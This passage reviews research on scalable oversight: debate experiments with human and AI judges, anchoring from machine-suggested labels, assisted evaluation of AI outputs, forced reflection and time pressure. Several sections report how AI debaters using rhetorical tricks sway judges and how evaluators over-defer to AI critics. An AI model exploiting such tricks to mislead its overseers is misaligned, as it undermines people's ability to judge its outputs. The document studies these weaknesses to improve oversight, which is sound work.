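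A judge's confidence after a debate may help a developer decide which verdicts to trust. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, judges were right 61 percent of the time overall and 74 percent of the time when their final confidence was at least 75. But in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), which used detective stories, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. A developer who wanted to discard low-confidence verdicts would first have to check that confident verdicts are more often right on its own tasks.

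### Panels of judges

A developer could also compensate for weak individual judges by combining several verdicts. Carro and colleagues tested this on existing data by putting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counting their votes. The majority was right in 43.1 percent of groups before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. When each vote was weighted by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, the highest final figure in the human experiments. Weighted voting was right in two more of the 72 groups than ordinary voting.

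Majority voting alone can explain most of the panels' advantage over individuals. If three judges are each right 60 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. Voting lowers accuracy when judges are usually wrong. If each of the three is right only 44 percent of the time, their majority is right about 41 percent of the time.

After the debate, panels in which most members had started with the correct general belief were right 83.3 percent of the time, and panels in which most had started with the wrong one were right 41.7 percent of the time. The gap was about 42 points, compared with 26 points for individual judges. Voting helped panels whose members mostly started with the correct belief, but not those whose members mostly shared the misconception. Someone assembling panels would want to spread judges with the misconception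 across them, but would first have to identify those judges.

Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In one condition, 127 people discussed the debate in small groups for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another, 105 people each discussed the debate with two AI models, and their accuracy went from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, a change that could be due to chance.

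### Mainstream and sceptical judges

Rahman and colleagues chose COVID-19 because people hold strong beliefs about it. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges assessed 121 specific claims, such as that talking can release droplets that stay in the air for 8 to 14 minutes. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant.

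| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Mainstream judges and sceptics both gained about 7 points from debate. The paper's headline figures, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, measure how much better judges did after debate than after consultancy. They differ mainly because consultancy harmed the mainstream judges' performance. A direct test of whether judges' beliefs changed the effect of debate relative to consultancy was not significant (p = 0.13).

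The consultancy results show that people with mainstream views can be more gullible than sceptics. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, mainstream judges gave it up 61 percent of the time and sceptics 39 percent. When a consultant argued against a wrong answer, the two groups changed their minds at similar rates (78 and 72 percent). Perhaps people who distrust official sources also distrust chatbots, though the experiment did not test this.

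These results are weaker evidence about less accurate evaluators than the judges' labels suggest. The sceptics began only 2 points behind in the debate sessions, so their general views hardly made them worse at judging specific claims. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, where the specific claims followed from the general belief, misinformed judges began 37 points behind. Researchers who want to know how an aid affects weaker evaluators need to measure accuracy on the task, because someone with an unpopular belief can still judge the items correctly.

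All 68 judges took part in consultancy first. Rahman and colleagues then kept 51 of them for debate, choosing people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate group was therefore more engaged and had already practised, so the comparison with consultancy is partly between different judges. Accuracy before each kind of session was similar, though, at 63.2 percent for debate and 61.4 percent for consultancy.

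### Persuasive style and self-reported expertise

Debate works as intended only if judges respond to the evidence rather than the delivery. Liu and colleagues tested this with 369 people, who each read one debate about a detective story with a known culprit. One AI model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side to use a rhetorical trick: legalistic jargon, unnecessary length, a logical fallacy, or constant references back to facts stated at the start. They used the tricks equally often for the true and the false accusation.

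The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7 to 11 points, but no single trick had a statistically significant effect. Average accuracy hardly changed, because the tricks helped true and false accusations alike, so a study that reported only accuracy would have missed the effect. Debaters trained to win could learn to use such tricks when arguing for the wrong side.

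The experiment probably overstates how much an arbitrary flourish would matter, because Liu and colleagues first tested the rewritten debates on six AI models. They showed people only the rewrites that moved at least one model towards the manipulated side and none away from it.

Self-reported expertise did not protect judges from being misled. Those who said they knew a debater's trick well were just as likely as other judges to side with the debater who used it, and experience of judging or taking part in debates did not reliably help either. People very familiar with mystery stories did worse, picking the true culprit 42 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for those who knew little about the genre (p = 0.048). This last finding is exploratory. Liu and colleagues related four measures of expertise to two outcomes, making eight comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and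 there were no real effects, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one would look significant.

The experiment also does not show that skill is useless. Only about 52 percent of judges identified the culprit, so there was little skill to detect, and each judge gave only one verdict, far too little to measure individual ability. Self-reported experience may have little to do with accuracy anyway.

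Judges who correctly named the manipulated side afterwards had chosen it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. This difference does not establish that noticing manipulation protects people from it, because Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, and someone who has just voted against a debater may be more willing to call that debater biased. The judges who correctly named the manipulated side were also no better than the others at finding the culprit.

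Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the accuser of the true culprit spoke first and 41 percent when that side spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker, but the stories in which that side spoke second may have been harder. There were only four stories, and each always had the same speaking order. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72 and 66 percent on the two stories in which the true accusation came first, and 51 and 29 percent on the other two.

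These results include few of the people most likely to judge carelessly. Participants had to pass a comprehension check within two attempts before they could start, and they had to spend a minimum time on each speech. Liu and colleagues then excluded 29 people who read faster than 400 words a minute and two who could not say what had happened in the story. Hurried judges might be more easily swayed by jargon and length, or they might skim past both.

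### Weaker AI models as judges

Researchers can also vary the judge's ability by using AI models of different strength. Elasky and colleagues had a model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agree or disagree with it, and a weaker model decide whether the solution was correct. In their version of consultancy, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic. They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions.

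They also examined how judges reached correct verdicts, particularly whether they checked the solution themselves or only summarised what the others had written. The ranges below cover versions with and without later rounds of argument.

| Judge | Task | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate | Checked, without a critic | Checked, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | 14.0 points | 94–99% | 97–98% |
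| gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59% | 1.4 points | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3-4B | Code | 52% | −0.2 points | 61–67% | 25–53% |
| Opus 4.5 | Logic | 29% | 15.7 points | 98–100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 13% | 14.0 points | 78–88% | 91–100% |

On the programming problems, only the strongest judge benefited, although its gain fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. The other two judges checked much less when they had a critic, as if they had left the work to it. Their scores did not fall, probably because their critics were about as good at spotting errors as they were. In the acceptance model, deferring to an equally accurate adviser changes nothing on average. Deferring would do harm if the critic got worse, and a developer who watched only the scores would have had no warning of that risk.

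This resembles widening without loss, but the judges also worked with different debaters. The two judges that gained nothing had critics with almost no advantage over them, so better critics might have helped them too. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. The judges in this experiment therefore benefited from something closer to a single critique than to a debate.

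Weak judges may do better if they have less to decide. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced debate with a procedure in which two models look for the source of their disagreement, and either may adopt the other's answer. On 620 difficult questions that one of the models had first answered correctly, AI judges averaged 62.1 percent with this procedure and 49.2 percent with debate.

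Jiang and colleagues compared judges of different ability using the same pair of advisers. The weakest judges did 6.3 points better with the collaborative procedure than with debate, while the two stronger tiers did 3.7 and 2.8 points worse. These averages cover only three judge models on three sets of questions, and two of the models were less than 2 points apart on one of the sets when working alone.

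GPT-4o-mini's deference to the advisers is a fairly clear explanation for the pattern. When the advisers agreed, which they nearly always did, it accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. Such deference almost closes the gap between judges, but it also makes even a good judge unlikely to notice when both advisers are wrong.

### How far AI judges can stand in for weak human judges

AI judges are useful for trying out materials. Liu and colleagues selected their rhetorical tricks by testing them on models, and the selected tricks then shifted people's judgments in the same direction. Results from AI judges can also help researchers decide what to look for in human judges, such as whether they stop checking once they have a critique to read.

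Language models playing human judges are a poor guide to which people will benefit from debate. Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either the correct or the wrong general belief, then showed it the same kind of debate. Its accuracy rose from 91.4 to 93.4 percent with the correct belief and fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent with the wrong one. The gap between the two conditions widened, whereas among people it narrowed. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved more like the human judges, since its accuracy with the wrong belief rose from 3.5 to 20.2 percent. An experimenter's conclusion about misinformed judges could depend on which model played them.

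Small models with no assigned belief also differed from the human judges. Debate lowered the accuracy of all three that Carro and colleagues tested, with Gemma-3-4B falling from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. These models started with more relevant knowledge than the human participants, who scored about 48 percent before reading anything, so the models had more correct answers that could change to wrong ones.

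Judges with similar average scores can make different mistakes. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges. After the same debates, it reached the same verdict as the person it was imitating 66 percent of the time. Judges with the same accuracy as these but unrelated errors would have agreed about 61 percent of the time. The imitation therefore captured little of what made one person's errors differ from another's, which researchers studying weaker evaluators need to know.

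Assigned beliefs are also an imperfect substitute for real ones. Carro and colleagues told their models to answer from a given perspective but to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, and they acknowledge that the models may have been balancing these two instructions rather than revising a belief. A small model may still resemble an unskilled person, but the experiments didn't reproduce boredom or the pressure to finish paid work quickly, so they provide almost no evidence about unmotivated or rushed judges.

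## Annotation studies with machine-suggested labels

Annotators often confirm or correct labels that a program has already assigned, a practice called pre-annotation. This can lead to anchoring, people's tendency to keep their judgments close to a value they have already seen.

Studies of pre-annotation often report how fast annotators work and how much they agree with each other, partly because many tasks have no answer key. Neither measure shows whether weaker annotators became more accurate.

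### Why agreement can rise without accuracy

Suppose two annotators answer yes-or-no questions. Working alone, one is right 80 percent of the time and the other 60 percent. A machine is right 70 percent of the time, and all three make their mistakes independently. Each annotator then adopts the machine's label on a random half of the items.

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
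| Stronger annotator's accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| Weaker annotator's accuracy | 60% | 65% |
| Average accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Agreement between the annotators | 56% | 68% |
| Average agreement with the machine | 58% | 79% |

The annotators agree more because they sometimes copy the same suggested label, including when it is wrong. Their average accuracy stays the same, and the stronger annotator gets worse. A researcher who treated the annotators' labels as the truth would estimate the machine's accuracy at 58 percent without suggestions and 79 percent with them (last row), although its true accuracy is 70 percent.

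In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016), Berzak, Huang and colleagues showed this problem with five trained students who marked the grammatical structure of 360 sentences. For each sentence, one student wrote labels from scratch and another corrected them. Two more students corrected the output of two programs, Turbo and RBG, without knowing where the labels came from. Both programs got about 82 percent of words right when scored against the labels that a student had started. Against the corrected Turbo labels, Turbo scored 89 percent and RBG 85. Against the corrected RBG labels, RBG scored 88 percent and Turbo 84.

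The fifth student compared the versions without knowing their origin and usually preferred the ones a person had started. This preference was strongest, at about 80 percent, where a reviewer had approved one program's answer and the other program disagreed. A second program could therefore help annotators find the suggestions that most need checking. The students still showed anchoring after months of practice, but the study had no novices to compare them with.

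Suggestions may do less damage when they are more accurate. Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, also studied grammatical labels and found that suggestions from a high-accuracy program made annotators faster and more consistent without reducing the quality of their work.

Some extra agreement is also harmless. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025) asked 18 volunteers to mark events in videos and label them, for example as normal or abnormal. Suggestions cut the average time by 23 percent and raised agreement between annotators from 0.62 to 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the change was in the start and end times of events. The variety of labels hardly changed, and annotators relabelled half of the suggested segments. With so few annotators,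 the study could easily have missed a small shift in the labels. It reports individual results only for speed, and 28 percent of the volunteers were no faster with suggestions.

### Assisted evaluation in 2024

Two 2024 studies reported higher agreement when people evaluated AI outputs with suggestions from GPT-4. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), professional translators marked errors in German translations and then scored each passage out of 100. Some saw likely errors that a program based on GPT-4 had already marked.

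Translators took 52 seconds per passage with machine-suggested error labels and 58 without them. The time per marked error fell much more, from 71 seconds to 31, but mainly because many of the marked errors came from the program. Translators working alone marked an average of 0.45 errors per passage, while those with suggestions marked 1.63. The program itself marked an average of 1.51.

The correlation between two translators' scores rose from 0.38 to 0.53 when a program highlighted possible errors. The program did not suggest scores, so Zouhar and colleagues concluded that over-reliance was low. But seeing the same highlights could lead both translators to lower their scores, even if some of the highlighted errors are not real. The assisted scores also matched expert annotations from an earlier project more closely than the unassisted scores did, which is better evidence of quality than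 agreement between translators.

Zouhar and colleagues got mixed results when they damaged translations by inserting nonsense that the program left unmarked. Translators with suggestions marked the nonsense 71 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for those without. However, those with suggestions scored the damaged version below the original in only 76 percent of cases, compared with 86 percent for those without. The researchers also warn that their method may favour translation systems built on the same model as the suggestions.

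*SODA-EVAL* (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2024) reports results for each annotator, which is rare. Five people rated 100 chatbot replies from 1 to 5, read a list of the faults GPT-4 had found, and could then revise their ratings. The average correlation between each annotator's ratings and the group's mean rose from 0.75 to 0.86. Two annotators moved much closer to GPT-4's own ratings, which they could not see, while one hardly moved.

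Mendonça and colleagues suggest that the two annotators whose ratings moved most had benefited most, perhaps because the mental load of the task had made them overlook faults. But they measured benefit by how much closer a rating came to GPT-4's. An annotator could do well on this measure by believing every fault GPT-4 reported, and could gain little if they already agreed with it. In a separate check, annotators judged 86 percent of GPT-4's fault reports correct, and most of the incorrect reports described faults that did not exist. The five annotators clearly responded differently to the same critiques, but without independent ratings nobody can tell whose judgment improved.

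### Suggested labels for subjective tasks

A later, larger experiment measured how much suggestions can change annotators' choices. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, collected over 7,000 annotations from 410 people. Most of them read quotations from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and chose which of 20 themes applied. Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some annotators saw themes suggested by GPT-4 or Meta's Llama, while others worked without suggestions.

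The suggestions did not save time. The unaided group in New York spent 54 seconds per quotation, while the groups with suggestions averaged between 66 and 91. Part of the difference may come from an extra question in which those groups rated the suggestions. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the others.

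Annotators also followed the suggestions closely. A majority chose 40 percent of GPT-4's labels when they couldn't see its suggestions, and between 81 and 87 percent when they could, depending on the display. All five annotators chose 8 percent of GPT-4's labels when they couldn't see its suggestions and 38 percent when the interface highlighted them in advance.

As a result, both models appeared to perform much better, although only the labels used as the answer key had changed. F1 scores run from 0 to 1 and fall when a model misses labels or adds wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 and Llama 0.44 against the majority labels of unaided annotators, but each scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

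The shift could also change a study's conclusions. Unaided annotators judged that 4 of the 200 quotations described vaccine decisions based on data. With GPT-4's suggestions, the number rose to 19, which made one of the rarest motivations look fairly common. The same shift could carry over to a reward model trained on such labels.

On a subjective task, annotators who move towards the model's labels are not necessarily making a mistake. Unaided annotators often disagreed with each other, and GPT-4 may have applied some themes more consistently. But Schroeder and colleagues point out that researchers would need evidence that the model's interpretation is better before treating the extra agreement as a sign of quality.

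The experiment cannot show whether the suggestions affected weaker annotators more. Each person took part in only one condition, so those who saw suggestions have no unaided score. Two comprehension questions per person are also far too few to measure skill.

Some teams now avoid anchoring by asking for a human judgment first. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) showed annotators the model's labels only after they had chosen their own. The model still helped by finding examples that people had overlooked, such as an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian. Other teams prefer to show the labels from the start. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 passages, and agreed with the model and with each other 70 to 80 percent of the time. The researchers then tried hiding the labels, but went back to showing them for another 160 passages.

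### When rejecting a suggestion takes more work

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task with known answers. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, which let them control the errors. Each person checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, where four of the suggested figures were wrong.

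Half of the annotators only had to say whether a figure was wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right one. The second group rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct. Its accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for the first group, but the difference was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for annotators' characteristics and time spent.

Beck and colleagues interpret the fall in corrections as a sign of less engagement. Having to find the right figure may instead have made people check their doubts before rejecting a suggestion. The requirement might affect weaker annotators differently, since someone who notices an error but can't find the right value has a strong reason to leave the suggestion unchanged. The study did not test this.

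Many mistakes seem to have come from a lack of understanding rather than effort. Annotators caught 82 percent of figures with altered digits, but only 31 percent of errors that required them to apply the rules for counting emissions. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of annotators made no clear difference, and it also did not matter whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong.

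### Annotators who like AI

Beck and colleagues also asked people about their attitudes to AI a week before the task. Those who viewed AI less favourably caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. This difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task.

The finding about attitudes comes from a minority of the annotators, because the rest never took the attitude survey. Only 1,230 of the 3,187 people who completed the survey went on to the annotation task, so the researchers recruited another 1,554 without asking about their attitudes. These recruits differed from the survey participants as a group and performed much like those most favourable to AI. They may have liked AI too, or they may have been less careful for other reasons. People who return for a second task a week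 later, as the survey participants did, could be unusually conscientious.

The advantage of disliking AI also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a sceptic accepts 30 percent of wrong suggestions and rejects 20 percent of right ones, while an enthusiast accepts 40 percent of wrong ones and rejects 15 percent of right ones. If four of seven suggestions are wrong, as in this experiment, the sceptic is right 74 percent of the time and the enthusiast 71 percent. If only a tenth are wrong, the sceptic is right 79 percent of the time and the enthusiast 82.5 percent. With these invented figures, the enthusiast does better whenever fewer than a third of the suggestions are wrong.

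Everyone in the experiment worked with suggestions, so it is unclear whether the sceptics were better at reading the tables to begin with or whether the suggestions misled them less. The same uncertainty applies to the differences that Beck and colleagues found by age, sex and ethnicity.

### Workers who avoid following the AI

Annotators can also follow suggestions too rarely. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers on Upwork to identify the objects in 50 blurred photographs. For each photograph, they gave an answer, saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 85 percent of the time, and could then switch to it. A personnel specialist would score their work to help decide whom to rehire at double the pay. Some workers knew that the specialist would see only their final accuracy, while others knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched.

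Workers switched to the recommended label on 30.5 percent of photographs when their switching was private and 26.2 percent when it was visible. Their final accuracy was 79.1 percent in the private group and 76.4 percent in the visible group. Workers in the visible group were no better at choosing which recommendations to reject. Almog calculated that randomly cancelling 14 percent of the private group's switches would have reduced its accuracy gain by about the same amount.

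The workers had some reason to worry. When Almog rehired some of them to rate other workers' records, they gave lower scores to people who had relied more on the AI, even though the raters' pay depended on choosing accurate workers. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their strong track records did not make them more willing to use the AI.

Every worker became more accurate after seeing the recommendations. No worker was as accurate as the AI alone, so even accepting recommendations at random would have helped on average. In the private group, accuracy rose from 55.3 to 79.1 percent, and workers accepted 64 percent of the recommendations that differed from their answers. Under the acceptance model, accepting that many at random would have added about 19 percentage points. The actual gain was nearly 24 points, so workers had some ability to tell good recommendations from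 bad ones.

Visibility had similar effects on workers with more and less experience on the platform, whether Almog measured experience by past jobs or by earnings. But past jobs are a poor substitute for measured skill, and Almog hired only people who had already done related work, so the experiment included no complete beginners. The experiment would also probably not detect a difference of 2 points between two equal halves of the workers, because the standard error of that comparison would be about 1.6.

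### Few comparisons by skill, language or pay

None of these annotation studies reports whether suggestions help people with low unaided accuracy more than those with high unaided accuracy. Caplin and colleagues made that comparison in their age-guessing experiment, but it remains rare in annotation research.

The studies also provide little evidence about language background. Zouhar and colleagues hired native German speakers, while most of the people recruited by Mendonça and colleagues were fluent but non-native speakers of English. Neither study compared native and non-native speakers on the same task. None of the studies varied the basic pay per item, though being paid per item might encourage annotators to hurry. Beck and colleagues tested only a bonus, and most annotators could not win it.

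Almog's data could fill part of the gap, because every worker gave an answer for each photograph before seeing the AI's recommendation. A researcher could measure skill on half of the photographs and benefit on the other half, then correct for attenuation. But the first answers might be less careful than unaided work, since workers knew they would see the recommendation.

Projects that collect a human judgment before showing the model's label, as *WhoSaidIt* did, could make the same comparison during ordinary annotation work. They would need experts who had not seen the model's labels to write an answer key for at least a sample of the items.

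## Checklists, forced reflection and time pressure

Asking annotators for their own judgment first stops them from simply copying, but it makes the work harder, as do checklists, imposed pauses and questions to answer before approving an output. Aids that demand effort should favour stronger evaluators, who have the knowledge and motivation to use them. But a rule that makes everyone stop and check should make the most difference to people who would not otherwise have checked.

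### Three ways to make people think first

In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, 199 crowdworkers picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then chose the best substitute for it from a second list of about ten. Someone guessing would find the ingredient 10 percent of the time and get both steps right 1 percent of the time. The simulated AI in the experiment was right 75 percent of the time.

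Two designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Three designs used cognitive forcing. In the first, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion. In the second, they answered alone and could then revise their answer. In the third, they waited 30 seconds, with a message on screen that the AI was processing the image. Each participant used two randomly chosen designs and answered 12 scored questions with each, including three that the AI got wrong.

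| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forced designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Both steps right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both steps right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, forced reflection more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient and cut the share who chose the AI's wrong suggestion from 64 to 48 percent. They still did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI. Across all questions, forced reflection made no significant difference compared with immediate advice.

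The averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72 to 67 percent on the questions the AI got right. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so this 5-point loss nearly cancelled a 19-point gain on the questions it got wrong. At these rates, forcing improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong on more than about a fifth of the questions. If the AI were wrong one time in ten, forcing would lower accuracy by 2 to 3 points, unless people treated a more reliable AI differently. The three forced designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a pause to a button.

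### Need for Cognition

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing was more helpful to people high in Need for Cognition, who were already better at the task. They measured the trait with four questions and split participants at the median. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for immediate advice and the second is for the forced designs.

| | High Need for Cognition | Low Need for Cognition | Widening of the gap |
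|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% | 4 points |
| Both steps right, AI wrong | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% | 6 points |
| Right ingredient, all questions | 66% → 68% | 45% → 44% | 3 points |
| Both steps right, all questions | 44% → 43% | 25% → 21% | 3 points |

The conclusion rests mainly on the second row, where the gain was significant for the high group but not for the low group. But the paper reports no test of whether the two groups' gains differ. Its published statistics imply a standard error of about 4 points for the 6-point difference and about 8 points for the 4-point difference in the first row. The two 3-point differences are smaller than their standard errors. All four differences suggest a widening gap, but they come from the same people and overlapping answers, so they are not independent evidence. A study would need roughly 750 participants to have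 an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 6 points.

The two groups found the missed ingredient at similar rates, so forcing seems to have made them recheck the photograph about equally often. They then had to choose a substitute without help, because the AI had ranked substitutes for the wrong ingredient. Among people who had found the right ingredient, about 38 percent of the high group and 23 percent of the low group also chose the best substitute. The wider gap in fully correct answers may therefore reflect skill or persistence in choosing a substitute, rather than a difference in how the groups responded to forcing.

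The results also do not fit the idea that less motivated people copy more. With immediate advice, the high group chose the AI's wrong ingredient 77 percent of the time and the low group 50 percent, though the low group made more mistakes of its own (38 percent, compared with 16 percent). When the AI was right, the high group found the ingredient about 85 percent of the time and the low group about 57 percent. The 21-point gap came entirely from questions where the advice was good and the low group failed to use it. Forcing is meant to stop people from following bad advice, which was not the low group's main problem.

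The audit compared forcing with immediate advice but did not compare the two groups' results without AI, so it cannot show whether AI advice itself widened or narrowed the gap between the groups.

### The people who were excluded, and the people who objected

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 people and excluded 49 of them, nearly a fifth, because they chose an ingredient that was not on the plate in more than 55 percent of their answers. None of the 49 answered any question correctly. They may have been clicking at random, and a developer would probably dismiss an annotator who worked like this. But they were the least engaged people in the study, so without them it provides little evidence about how forcing affects such evaluators.

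The filter may also have favoured the forced designs. The AI always suggested an ingredient that was on the plate, even when it was the wrong one, so someone who copied every suggestion would have passed. But a careless person who never clicked the button to see the suggestion could easily have failed. This bias is probably smaller because each participant worked with two designs rather than one.

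Motivated participants liked the forcing designs less than the others did. On a five-point scale, their trust in the AI was 3.9 with immediate advice and 3.6 with the forcing designs, and their interest in using the system regularly fell by a similar amount. The less motivated participants' ratings hardly changed. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that less motivated people might benefit from stricter designs and still accept them.

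This may matter more for products than for paid evaluation. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva predicts that ordinary users will abandon systems that demand mental effort, while doctors and lawyers may tolerate them. Annotators often can't choose their interface, but they can still click through a prompt without thinking.

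### Questions about an AI's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forced reflection on longer AI outputs. They asked 214 people to review an AI's work on five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or reorganising the minutes of a meeting. For each task, the AI showed a multi-step plan and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a planted error: a missing step, a wrong step or irrelevant extra steps.

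Before giving their final feedback, one group picked a step in the plan and identified an assumption behind it. Another group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. The researchers counted feedback as accurate if the participant identified the planted error or correctly found none.

The group that looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, and the group that imagined a failed step missed the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group that answered no questions. The right kind of question may help, but these comparisons do not show that it is better than asking no questions.

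A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, reversed the order of the four groups. The assumptions group had the lowest accuracy, at 33 percent, and the group that imagined a failed step had the highest, at 58 percent. People also appeared more accurate on the tasks with planted errors, although they were less accurate on them in the unadjusted figures. Ghosh and colleagues describe the two analyses as consistent. Counting mistakes as successes in the adjusted analysis would explain both reversals. In that case, looking for assumptions raised accuracy to about 67 percent, compared with 48 percent for people who answered no questions. If the coding was correct, looking for assumptions lowered accuracy.

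Unlike the earlier experiment, the paper tests whether the effects of the questions depended on personal traits. The researchers surveyed participants about traits including Need for Cognition, open-minded thinking and trust in AI. Allowing the effects to vary with such traits did not significantly improve the model of accuracy (p = 0.27), and reversed coding would not change this result. But with 214 people divided among four groups, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

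Interviews with 12 other people suggest how such questions might narrow a gap. Five had started with the draft and paid less attention to the plan, and seven had not opened the source material until the AI had answered. The questions led people to examine steps they had overlooked and to return to the sources. A reviewer who always does both would gain little from the questions. One interviewee, who preferred to work without them, complained that imagining a failed step "interrupted my thought process".

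Participants rated the two kinds of question together as more helpful than either kind alone, but the group that answered both was not significantly more accurate than the others. A developer who asks annotators which aids they find useful could therefore pick one that doesn't make them more accurate.

Designers can also force users to think by giving partial explanations, in which the AI withholds some of its reasons and the user has to work out the rest. De Jong and others tested these in 2025, and Ghosh and colleagues report that this and related kinds of explanation have reduced over-reliance. Partial explanations might still widen a gap in knowledge between users, since research on expertise reversal would predict that experts can fill in the missing reasons more easily than novices.

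### Checklists

Doctors used checklists to force reflection long before anyone applied the idea to AI advice. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that many diagnostic errors come from biased or faulty reasoning about the available information rather than a lack of knowledge. They also cite studies in which checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and other aids used during diagnosis improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about bias in advance.

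This evidence may not apply to annotators who lack expertise. A doctor who jumps to a conclusion may know the alternative diagnosis and need only a reminder to consider it. A checklist of reminders should thus help evaluators who make mistakes through haste or inattention more than those who lack the necessary knowledge.

None of the three forced designs in the meal experiment was a checklist, although Communications of the ACM names a checklist as one form of obstruction in its account of the experiment. The closest equivalents in the oversight experiments are Ghosh and colleagues' questions and the lists of research questions that Recchia and colleagues gave participants, which did not improve accuracy. Both were open-ended, whereas many items in a good rubric, such as whether a reply contains exactly five suggestions, have a definite answer.

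A trial of checklists would also have to separate the effect of their content from the effect of the interruption they cause. On a statistics blog, Jessica Hullman argues that researchers should treat the effect of simply making people stop and think as a baseline for judging more elaborate aids. A trial could give one group a checklist and another a pause of the same length. If both groups improved equally, the checklist items would be adding nothing. Hullman also warns that a focus on simple interruptions can hide differences in why people were thoughtless and how they react. She expects the harder cases to be people who reason carefully from a mistaken belief, since a pause gives them no new information to correct it.

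### Rushed evaluators

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of time pressure with logic puzzles in which people prescribed medicines to sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and rules linking symptoms to medicines. The best medicine earned full marks, and a workable but inferior one earned half. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, an inferior one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent, for an average score of 70 percent.

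In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half saw a countdown for the whole session and a recommended limit of 60 seconds for each puzzle, which turned red once it had passed. Some people worked alone, some saw the AI's advice immediately, some saw it only after giving their own answer, and some received a random mixture. Over-reliance in the table is the share of the AI's inferior or wrong recommendations that people followed.

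| Help | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Over-reliance, no timer | Over-reliance, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 51% | | |
| Advice first | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |

Without help, the rushed people scored 15 points lower than the others. When both groups saw the AI's advice first, the gap shrank to 3 points, even though the rushed people followed its bad recommendations more often. The advice raised rushed people's scores by 23 points and unhurried people's by 11. As the acceptance model predicts, deferring to an AI that scored 70 percent did little harm to people who would have scored 51 percent alone.

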